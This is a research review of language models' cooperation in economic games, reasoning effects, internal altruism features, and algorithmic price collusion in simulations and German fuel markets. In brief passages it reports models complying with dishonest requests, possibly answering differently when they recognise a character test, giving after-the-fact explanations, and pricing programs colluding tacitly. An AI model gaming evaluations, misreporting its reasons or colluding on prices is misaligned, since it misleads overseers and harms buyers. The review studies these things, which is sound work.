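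Neither main experiment tested a cooperative persona with a lasting partner. In theory, this persona should do badly, because a person who knows that the agent will never retaliate earns most by always defecting. But a friendly conversation before every round might make defecting harder. Researchers could test this by giving GPT-5.2 each of the three personas and randomly assigning people to either keep the same partner or get a new one every round, with and without chat. The experiment would also show whether the fair persona keeps its advantage over an agent that announces tit-for-tat and sticks to it.

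## The default tendencies of language models

A firm that uses a language model to manage its orders may describe the job in detail but say nothing about fairness or retaliation. How the model treats suppliers then depends on its default tendencies, which are how it behaves when given a task but no persona. In games, these tendencies differ widely between models and can change sharply from one version to the next.

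### The first models

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other early models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10. GPT-4 did not forgive even a single defection. It still rarely forgave when the researchers reordered and relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and added cover stories.

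When GPT-4 was then told in advance that the other player would defect only once, it defected in every round, which earns the most points against a player who will cooperate anyway. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again. GPT-4's apparent grudge may therefore have been partly a calculation about a game with a known end.

GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. Each player earned 10 points when both chose that player's favourite, 7 when both chose the other activity, and nothing when their choices differed. People often solve this game by taking turns, which earns each player an average of 8.5 points per round. Against a program that took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it matched only half the time and averaged 5 points. It could predict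 the program's moves, but by default it did not use these predictions. It coordinated better with both programs and people when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

By contrast, *Nicer Than Humans* found that two early models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, cooperated more than people typically do. The models played 100 rounds against opponents who chose at random, and readily forgave those who defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. Anwar and Georgalos also describe earlier research in which models cooperated at high rates but barely responded to the probability that the game would continue or to the reward for cooperating, both of which strongly affect how people play.

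### Cooperation rates in 2026

Affonso's comparison of 25 models found cooperation rates between 1.5% and 71.5% in games where cooperating is costly.

| Developer | Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% to 40% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet and Opus, 4.5 and 4.6 | 69% to 71.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
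| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |

The same models were much more alike in games of coordination (scores of 0.62 to 0.85) and strategic depth (0.54 to 0.90). Affonso concludes that capability tests cannot reveal how cooperative a model is. The paper's headline figure, a 48-fold difference in cooperation, exaggerates the contrast because the lowest cooperation score is close to zero, which inflates the ratio. The contrast is still clear on a 100-point scale, where the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 70 points for cooperation, 23 for coordination and 36 for strategic depth.

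Models with similar cooperation rates can also follow different strategies. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, where three newer models played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against generous and extortionate zero-determinant programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 57% of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54% and Gemini 3 in 52%. On average, the three cooperated 91% of the time with generous programs and 18% with extortionate ones.

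The game had a known last round. In that round, against a generous program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the researchers had described the opponent as cooperative, but did so less reliably if they had described it as competitive. GPT-5.2 almost never defected first in Anwar and Georgalos's games with people, but those games had no known last round. A supplier whose contract with a program like GPT-5.2 has a fixed end date might want to be paid in advance for the final delivery.

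Even the last-round results depend on the set-up. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last of Affonso's ten rounds, but the Gemini 3 model in de Melo and colleagues' games often did. The two studies used different opponents and payoffs, and only de Melo and colleagues described the opponent's reputation.

### Human averages without human players

A model can match the average behaviour of a human group without acting like the individuals in it. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with people from an earlier experiment. In one version, 625 players each occupied a point on a grid and played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours.

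The nine models produced very different levels of cooperation. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did. On the grid, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and the Llama 4 players 29%. But the Llama 4 players differed less from one another than people did. The standard deviation across individuals on the grid was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for the model. When the neighbours changed every round, it was 21 points for people and 5 for the model. The model's players also responded differently than people did to what their neighbours had just done.

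Making a fifth of the players choose at random brought the fluctuations in cooperation on the grid closer to the human pattern, but players' responses to their neighbours still did not match those of humans. The match in average cooperation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose Llama 4 for how well it fitted the human average on that same grid.

De Melo and colleagues' data also show that runs of one model against the same opponent mostly repeat each other, whereas people vary more. With the effects of other factors set aside, the opponent's strategy explained 96% of the variation in Claude 3.5's cooperation, compared with 18% in a human experiment with the same design.

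Some language models also respond differently from people when partners change. As described earlier, people in one experiment cooperated half as often when their partner kept changing. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi Mini's cooperation rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones. Qwen's constant cooperation is odd because it was instructed to maximise its own points.

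### Where the defaults come from

Language models are first trained on vast amounts of text, including game theory textbooks. In de Melo and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all named tit-for-tat when explaining their moves. Affonso suggests that shared training text explains why models from different developers are similarly good at auctions and coordination. It explains cooperation rates less well, because they vary so much between models that were probably trained on much of the same text.

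Developers then train the model further, often on human ratings of its answers or, at Anthropic, on a set of written principles. Affonso attributes most of the differences in cooperation to this stage, because a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did. That is only a correlation, and cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 54% among OpenAI's models alone. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They found that Llama models that other people had altered to stop them refusing requests cooperated at different rates from the originals. Since each pair started from the same model, the change in later training must have affected how the altered model played.

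The deployer's instructions come last and can override much of this, as the three personas did in the experiment with Chinese students. Affonso cites work by Köbis and colleagues in which language models followed requests to act dishonestly 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people. But some defaults are hard to shift. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models with 20 characters, including a selfish charmer and a man who retaliates if betrayed. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, cooperated throughout most of their games anyway.

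### Step-by-step reasoning and greed

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them solve harder problems. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether this reasoning also makes models less cooperative. The title comes from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who found that people who decided quickly cooperated more than those who took longer. Researchers still dispute whether intuition explains that result.

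The first experiment used a public goods game like that of Makovi and colleagues. Each of four players either kept 100 points or contributed them all, and each contribution returned 50 points to the contributor and 200 to the group as a whole. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered in one step. When Li and Shirado required five or six steps, its contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by 58%.

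A rate of 96% has little room to rise, so some of the fall could come from any change that made the answers less predictable. But random answers would produce a rate of about 50%, not 33%. The written steps suggest that reasoning lowered the rate by supplying a goal as well as a calculation. The prompt did not tell GPT-4o what to aim for, yet in the example that Li and Shirado print, its fifth and last step was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest.

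The second experiment compared models with and without built-in reasoning in six games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who received double. In the dictator game, the model divided 100 points between itself and a partner. The table lists the result without reasoning, followed by the result with reasoning.

| Models compared | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Contributed, public goods game | Share given, dictator game |
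|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 100%, 0% | 64%, 0% | 50%, 10% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in all 15 comparisons, although DeepSeek's drop from 3% to 0% could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model can be uncooperative even without built-in reasoning.

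GPT-4o and o1 are separate models and may differ in more than reasoning, as may the Gemini and DeepSeek pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B provide cleaner tests, since each is one model with reasoning switched off or on. In the prisoner's dilemma, switching reasoning on lowered Qwen's cooperation by 100 percentage points and Claude's by 4. The size of the drop must have depended on the rest of each model's training.

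The other three games measured whether a model would give up points to punish unfairness. In one, a player takes 30 points from another, and the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with reasoning punished less than their counterparts without reasoning in one of the three games but more in the other two, so the claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning consistently reduces such punishment is too strong.

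### What happened to the groups

In the third experiment, groups of four models played ten rounds of the public goods game. A group that cooperated fully would have gained 4,000 points. Groups of GPT-4o players gained an average of 3,932, and groups of o1 players gained 740.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less and less, while o1 contributed a little more. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at about 57% and ended below 50%. A firm that compared the two models in a mixed group would pick o1, but if every firm did so, they would all earn less.

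Li and Shirado did not tell the models that there would be ten rounds, partly because the models' training data might have included the claim that cooperation is the best policy in repeated games. The prompt described future interaction only as uncertain, so for the models these were not quite repeated games. A selfish player who expects more rounds has a reason to contribute, since it may keep the others contributing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models act when they seek immediate gains than of how they would treat a partner they expect to keep.

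Li and Shirado suggest that the models give spontaneously because human raters reward generous answers. They attribute the greed to reasoning methods that originated in programs for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They did not test either idea.

### Newer models and longer games

Several other studies give conflicting evidence on whether reasoning makes models selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven identical models played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, a model could join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. Out of 20 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4. People in a similar earlier experiment contributed 18.3.

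That ranking fits the paper's title, but the results for one model, OpenAI's o3-mini, do not. Its level of reasoning is adjustable, and it contributed 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its contributions at the high setting were uneven, with at least 15 tokens in 66% of cases and at most 5 in 30%.

Affonso's data include two models tested with and without extended thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate differed by half a percentage point between the two settings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended thinking and 26.5% with it. This is a weak test of whether reasoning affects cooperation, because even the standard versions wrote out some reasoning before each choice.

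De Melo and colleagues found no general fall in cooperation between generations of models. Claude 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both cooperated in 57% of rounds, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 43% for GPT-4o to 54% for GPT-5.2. The newer models reason before answering, but they also differ from the older ones in their data, size and safety training. In the main runs, the researchers also asked the newer models, but not the older ones, to explain every move. If explaining a choice changes it, as the researchers' caution about the older models implies, the two generations are not strictly comparable.

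None of these studies repeats Li and Shirado's single-round games on newer models, so that result may still hold. A self-interested player gains by defecting in a single round, but by cooperating for most of a long game with a partner who reciprocates. Reasoning may therefore bring a model's choices closer to self-interest, which lowers cooperation in single-round games and raises it in long games with such partners.

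De Melo and colleagues' harmony game supports this explanation. In that game, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so the players' interests don't conflict. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and the newer ones always cooperated. GPT-4o sometimes defected to match a competitive opponent, although this lowered its score.

### Can capability and disposition be separated?

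The harmony game shows that a model may defect because it has misunderstood the payoffs, so a low cooperation rate does not always indicate an uncooperative disposition. Li and Shirado's results show that switching on reasoning, which improves a model's abilities, can also change how it treats others.

But once a model understands a game, something other than understanding determines whether it cooperates. When they reasoned, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating and Qwen3-30B stopped. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all played the harmony game perfectly but made different choices in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma.

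To measure a language model's tendency to cooperate usefully, researchers would first check that the model interprets the payoffs correctly. They would then report its cooperation rate along with the reasoning setting and the instructions, because the tendency depends on the model, the setting and the instructions together. A firm that changes the reasoning setting to save money may also change how its program treats suppliers.

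### Altruism inside a model

If disposition is partly separate from ability, it might be possible to change one inside the model without changing the other. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, using the dictator game. The model gave away 46% of its money by default, 49% when the prompt described it as generous, and 22% when the prompt described it as selfish. People give about 28% on average.

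The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts, or 0.024% of the total. To test whether these features caused the giving, they kept the generous prompt but set the features to the levels recorded under the selfish prompt.

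Some of the 2,048 features are more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, and others are more active in quick associations. Replacing the activity of 328 reasoning features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the gap between the two prompts. Replacing the activity of 327 quick-association features lowered it by 1 point, and replacing that of randomly chosen features from the rest lowered it by 0.6 points.

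Features linked to fairness, with words such as "split" and "equal", appeared mostly in the reasoning group, while features linked to self-interest appeared in both groups. At least in this model, the features do not divide simply into generous intuition and greedy reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the features into a single adjustment that they could apply without a persona. In a trust game, where the model decides how much of its money to invest with another player, adjusting it in the generous direction raised the investment from 16% to 43%, and adjusting it in the selfish direction lowered the investment to 3%. The adjustment barely changed the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles. This is early evidence that a model's disposition can change while its ability stays the same, although three puzzles are a very small test.

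The features come from comparing the words "generous" and "selfish", so they may show how the model follows an instruction about character, but not why it gives away nearly half its money without one. The result also comes from one small model, and larger ones may work differently.

### How well the results survive a change of setting

A firm needs to know whether a tendency measured in a game will persist when the model handles real orders. At a minimum, the tendency must persist when the game changes slightly. GPT-4 remained unforgiving under such changes, but other results are less robust.

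- **Description of the partner.** De Melo and colleagues' newer models cooperated 62% of the time when a sentence at the start described the opponent as cooperative and 42% when it described the opponent as competitive. The opponents played the same strategies in both cases.
- **Language.** According to Leon and colleagues, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) found that models cooperated more when the instructions were in English than when they were in Arabic or Mandarin.
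- **Form of messages.** In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), models with cooperative or selfish personas exchanged either words or numbers. Over repeated games, words partly protected GPT-4o's cooperation, while the same change undermined DeepSeek-V3's.
- **Stakes.** Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it had more points to start with.
- **Length of the record.** In *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answering without written reasoning, cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round, 59% with ten and 25% with 80. Llama and Gemma models stayed at almost exactly 100% throughout.

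The last of these matters for any program that keeps a long history. A ten-round test would mislead a tester about how GPT-OSS-20B might treat a supplier after years of orders, but it would be accurate for the Llama models. The tester cannot know whether a model's short-test results will hold without running the longer test.

Familiarity with famous games is harder to rule out, because a model can recognise a game from its payoffs even when the prompt uses neutral labels. A model that recognises a test of its character may also give the answer its developers would prefer. In either case, it may behave differently in situations that don't resemble a game.

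Researchers could check this by putting the same incentives into an ordinary task, such as a year of purchase orders and delivery notes, and comparing the models' choices with those they make in the game presented on its own. Affonso planned to test cover stories but did not do so at scale.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

Asking a model how it decides can't replace observing what it does, because it may produce its reasons after the fact, as de Melo and colleagues warn. This may be true even when its explanations look reliable because they closely match its play. In Affonso's study, for example, Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round nine and about strategy and defection in round ten, just as their play changed.

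Their own experiment contains a mismatch of this kind. After each round, the models received a picture of the opponent's face showing joy, regret, anger or no emotion. These expressions affected the newer models' stated expectations of cooperation, but had no clear overall effect on whether those models cooperated. Someone who looked only at the stated expectations would have overestimated how much a friendly face affected the models' behavior.

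Real consequences could also change the choices language models make. Leon and colleagues cite Lönnqvist and colleagues, who found that people's personalities predicted how they played a prisoner's dilemma only when real money was at stake. Researchers cannot pay a language model, so every game they give it resembles the version played without real money.

### Updates

Affonso's figures show defection rising from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 94% with GPT-5 Mini. A firm that switched from the first to the second would get a program that defects almost twice as often, which would be enough to surprise a supplier. Affonso warns that it would defect 33 times as often, but that number comes from comparing the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model.

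Updates do not all change cooperation in the same direction either. Google's models became more cooperative over the same period, and the larger GPT-5.4 was back at 48%. Affonso also cites a comparison of AI shopping assistants by Allouah and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness tracker for 45% of purchases and GPT-5.1 chose it for 6%. Those two models come from different developers, and choosing a product isn't cooperation, but the example shows how much a service's behavior can depend on the model behind it, even when the rest of the service stays the same.

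### Evidence that would settle the question

A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts the behaviour it is supposed to forecast. To establish this for cooperation games, researchers would first have several models play the games and write down how they expect each to behave at work, such as how often it will pay late after a supplier delivers less than was ordered. They would then assign the models at random to comparable suppliers and record what happens over many months. The game scores would have to predict the results better than the models' capability scores do, and do so again after the models are updated.

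None of the game studies described here also observed their models doing paid work outside the laboratory. Affonso notes that whether the results transfer to conversations with real economic stakes still needs to be tested.

Comparisons between games offer some indirect evidence. In Affonso's data, models that cooperated more also tended to trust more, and the adjustment that Zhang and colleagues found in one game shifted behaviour in several others. But models that cooperated about 70% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand a smaller share when they negotiated over a sum of money. Negotiation is a large part of a purchasing program's job, so a firm that chose its model by cooperation rate could still end up with a hard bargainer.

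## Pricing and bargaining algorithms in markets

Many sellers let software set their prices. In a sample of best-selling items on Amazon, Chen, Mislove and Wilson found that more than a third of sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. For rival sellers, cooperating means not undercutting each other, so strategies that sustain cooperation can cost buyers money.

### How two programs can keep prices high

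Competition law forbids managers from agreeing on a price to avoid a price war. Two pricing programs may reach the same price without exchanging a message, which economists call tacit collusion. If one program tries a lower price and the other responds with its own cut, both earn less for several periods. After many such episodes, a program that gives enough weight to future profits can learn that cutting the price costs more than it brings in.

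*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated such a market with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. In each period, two programs chose among 15 prices, with a record of only the prices both had charged in the previous period. They had no instruction to collude and no way to communicate.

Each unit cost 1 to make. Firms competing in a single period would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain, (π − πN)/(πM − πN), where π is a firm's average profit, πN its profit under competition and πM its profit under monopoly. The gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It averaged between 0.70 and 0.90 across the learning settings they tried, and 0.85 in the setting they examined most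 closely.

Many pairs settled at a price of about 1.78. The study's demand formula gives the following results per 100 potential customers:

| Price both sellers charge | Profit of each seller | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competition) | 22.3 | 94 |
| 1.78 (a common result) | 32.3 | 83 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 33.7 | 73 |

When the price rises from 1.47 to 1.78, the two sellers together gain 20. Buyers lose about 27, because most of them pay more and 11 stop buying.

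### Cut, punishment and return

Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period and then letting both programs follow the rules they had learned. The table shows the effect of a cut from 1.78 to 1.62, close to the most profitable single cut. The prices that follow are approximate averages from the study, and the profits are calculated from its demand formula.

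| Stage | Price of the program that cuts | Rival's price | Profit of the program that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32.3 |
| The cut | 1.62 | 1.78 | 35.5 |
| Next period | 1.54 | 1.54 | 25.0 |
| After five to seven periods | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32.3 |

The forced price cut gains the program 3.2, but the program loses 7.3 in the next period alone. It loses a little more as prices gradually climb back. The cut was unprofitable in over 95% of cases, and it lowered the program's total profit, with later profits discounted, by 3% to 4% on average.

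The programs never learned grim trigger, a strategy that punishes any price cut permanently. Calvano and colleagues explain that one program, exploring at random, would soon have undercut the other and trapped both in a long price war. A temporary punishment lets the programs recover from such accidental price cuts.

Collusion weakened under the conditions where theory predicts it should. The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It fell to 16% when the programs valued profit in the next period at only 35% of the same profit now, since future punishment does little to deter a program that gives future profits little weight. The gain fell below 60% when a rival entered and left the market at random.

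In a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods of learning to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes, although profits began to rise much earlier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in the same kind of market, though only in some runs. It is also uncertain how many firms use anything like Q-learning. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that the method is widespread in real pricing.

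### Do the programs really deter price cuts?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the simulation with 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same high prices. A forced one-period price cut was again unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the researchers doubt that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

When a program was forced to raise its price, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it did after an undercut. This is odd for a rule that is supposed to protect high prices, but it doesn't rule out a punishment strategy, which may respond to any departure from the usual price, in either direction.

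The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it seems. In 914 pairs, the two rules led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every one of the 225 possible starting points. Such a pair will return to those prices after any disturbance, whether or not the disturbance was caused by cheating. Even pairs of programs with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took almost three times as long.

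Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against each partner's fixed rule, allowing any sequence of prices instead of a single price cut. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the program's actual play. In most pairs, then, at least one program kept its price high although a better plan existed, and had stopped experimenting before finding one.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that nobody could gain much by exploiting the trained programs, and put the average loss from imperfect play at 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think their own, higher figure is compatible with this one because Calvano and colleagues considered changing only one price at a time. Part of the difference comes from training, since the possible gain fell to 10.4% when they trained five pairs of programs until the rules were stable, as Calvano and colleagues did. Five pairs are too few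 to estimate the usual gain.

The evidence for high prices in this simulation is therefore strong, and simple undercutting usually fails. The evidence that the programs deter each other from undercutting with a credible threat is much weaker. Buyers pay the same price either way, but the explanation affects what might lower it.

One possible way to disrupt collusion between pricing programs is to change their partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped all learning and matched each program with one from a different pair. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The programs had learned rules that worked with one partner rather than a general disposition to collude. But the effect may be temporary. When Calvano and colleagues let their programs keep learning after a similar change of partners, the profit gain dropped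 from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Programs can also raise prices without learning anything. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) model firms whose software responds automatically to rivals' prices, and find that such simple rules can raise prices even when firms compete. A firm has little reason to cut its price if it knows its rival's software will match the cut within minutes. For this reason, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against treating high algorithmic prices as proof of collusion.

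### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations disclose their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between selling price and costs.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers had to infer it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a separate article by two members of the team (Clark and Ershov 2023), describes the method. The team looked for sudden, lasting changes in four measures of each station's pricing: how many times a day it changed prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its largest changes in at least two measures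 fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Comparing stations that adopted pricing software with those that did not would mislead if, for example, stations with rising profits were more likely to buy it. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise the software, and its decision depends less on conditions at any single station than the station's own decision does.

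By this method, adopting pricing algorithms raised stations' margins by roughly 15%. Petrol prices rose by a much smaller percentage. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, drivers would pay 1.2 cents more. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all the stations adopted the algorithms.

| Stations in the local market | Change in margins |
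|---|---|
| One, which adopts | No increase |
| Two, one of which adopts | No change |
| Two, both of which adopt | 28% increase |

The figures for two stations come from a 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors, which put the average effect outside monopoly markets at 9%. For markets of two or three stations where all adopted, Clark and Ershov report almost 40%, while the summary of a talk by Ershov at the Marketing Science Institute (MSI, 2024) gives 30%. The pattern is more reliable than any one of these figures.

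The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, a station without competitors should have profited too. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The simulated programs did not distinguish between cuts and rises in this way. The speed of the response matters because a price cut is profitable only until the rival reacts. In the simulated market, a cut that earns an extra 3.2 per period earns 32 in total if the rival takes ten periods to react, but only 3.2 if it takes one.

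None of this proves that the programs colluded. A station might show two sudden changes because it has a new manager, not because it adopted the software. If such errors are random, they probably make the measured effect too small. Relying on brand decisions is a more serious weakness, because it works only if those decisions affected margins through the software alone. A brand that promoted the software in 2017 may also have told its stations to stop starting price wars, which would raise margins only at stations with rivals. Clark and Ershov add that nobody outside the industry knows whether competing stations bought the same program. If they did, a shared supplier with access to all their data could have coordinated prices without any program having to learn about its rivals.

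### Human sellers and language models

Most markets still contain some human sellers. Werner (2025) compared self-learning programs with people in the same laboratory market. With two firms, each additional program either raised prices or left them unchanged. With three firms, programs weakened competition if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. *Pricing algorithms in hybrid competition between human actors and algorithms*, a project summary from DICE, a competition research institute in Düsseldorf, reports that programs in mixed markets develop strategies that encourage people to cooperate. A human seller might therefore help to overcharge buyers simply by learning that undercutting the program is unprofitable.

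In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to hand their pricing to a program that colluded when it played against itself, whereas Werner decided which firms had a program. Many participants handed over their pricing, but the researchers found only limited evidence that this made markets more collusive. People repeatedly overrode the program or undercut the prices that other firms' programs set, which discouraged further adoption. Real firms may be more patient if they know that such software is profitable, so the experiment probably understates the risk of collusion.

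Language models can set prices too. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that small changes in the wording of the models' instructions shifted the prices they charged. A manager who rewords those instructions could therefore make tacit collusion more or less likely without realizing it.

Sellers can coordinate on more than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research from 2024 in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided a market by specialising in different products, without communicating directly. Each firm then faced less competition for its chosen product. A regulator who looked only for matching prices could miss this.

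### Claiming value and reaching a deal

Where sellers post prices, buyers can only accept them or go elsewhere. In a negotiation, either side can make an offer. A tough offer gives the side making it better terms if the other accepts, but it is less likely to be accepted.

Suppose a firm's purchasing program makes a supplier one offer for a delivery worth 100 to the firm. The supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100, and the supplier accepts any offer that covers it.

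| Offer | Chance of a deal | Firm's gain per deal | Firm's average gain per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 50 | 8.3 |
| 70 | 50% | 30 | 15 |
| 90 | 83% | 10 | 8.3 |

The middle offer is best for the firm. But a manager who judged the program only by the deals it closed would prefer the offer of 50, because it has the largest gain per deal. The manager might not notice that five out of six negotiations failed.

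*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) studied this trade-off in a large competition where entrants wrote instructions for language-model agents, which then negotiated with each other. The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score how much each set of instructions stressed warmth and dominance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They describe warmth as crucial to success, and examined its link with how often agents reached deals. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes.

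The researchers compare warmth with "niceness" in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which tit-for-tat won. The comparison is loose, because a nice strategy in Axelrod's sense is never the first to defect, whereas a warm agent may be friendly and still make a stingy offer. The warmth scores are also only correlated with the results, and entrants who asked for warmth may have written more careful instructions in other ways too. Nor can a competition between agents show how people respond to a warm program.

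People may well respond differently. Earlier experiments showed that many people exploit a machine that always gives way, so a warm agent might close more deals with human suppliers but on worse terms. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning human negotiators to four versions of one agent, each combining warm or cold wording with firm or soft offers.

Having their own agent doesn't guarantee shoppers a good deal either. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso on shoppers who let a language model choose products for them. In that work, platforms and sellers each learned to exploit biases in the shopping agents, and their methods reinforced each other without any agreement. The shopper loses even if the sellers don't collude.

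### A stronger model or different instructions

A firm that installs a newer model and rewrites its instructions in the same week cannot tell which change affected its results. The two effects can be very different. In the purchasing example, suppose the older model cannot determine what a delivery costs the supplier, but the newer one can calculate it exactly.

| Model and instructions | Offer | Firm's average gain | Supplier's average gain |
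|---|---|---|---|
| Older, maximise the firm's gain | 70 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Older, be generous | 85 | 11.3 | 16.9 |
| Newer, maximise the firm's gain | Just above cost | 30 | 0 |
| Newer, split the gain equally | Halfway between cost and 100 | 15 | 15 |

The newer model closes every profitable deal, so it raises the total gain to 30 under either set of instructions. How the firm and the supplier split that gain depends on the instructions. The supplier does worst when the firm uses the newer model with selfish instructions, and would gain from the upgrade only if the firm also told the model to share.

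To separate the effect of the model from that of its instructions, a researcher would have to run both models under both sets of instructions with comparable suppliers. Entrants in the negotiation competition submitted instructions, so its results on warmth and dominance show little about what a stronger model would add. The pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues likewise isolate the effect of wording when the model stays fixed. The two effects are harder to separate in real models than in the table, because a better model may also follow its instructions more closely.

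### What competition law forbids

In 2026, price-fixing law in the United States and the European Union still depends mainly on whether firms have coordinated, rather than on how high their prices are. Rivals who agree to fix prices through software break the law, just as they would if they agreed in a meeting. But when programs learn separately to keep prices high, there is no such agreement. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a firm's independent decision to adopt pricing software would not violate competition law in most countries.

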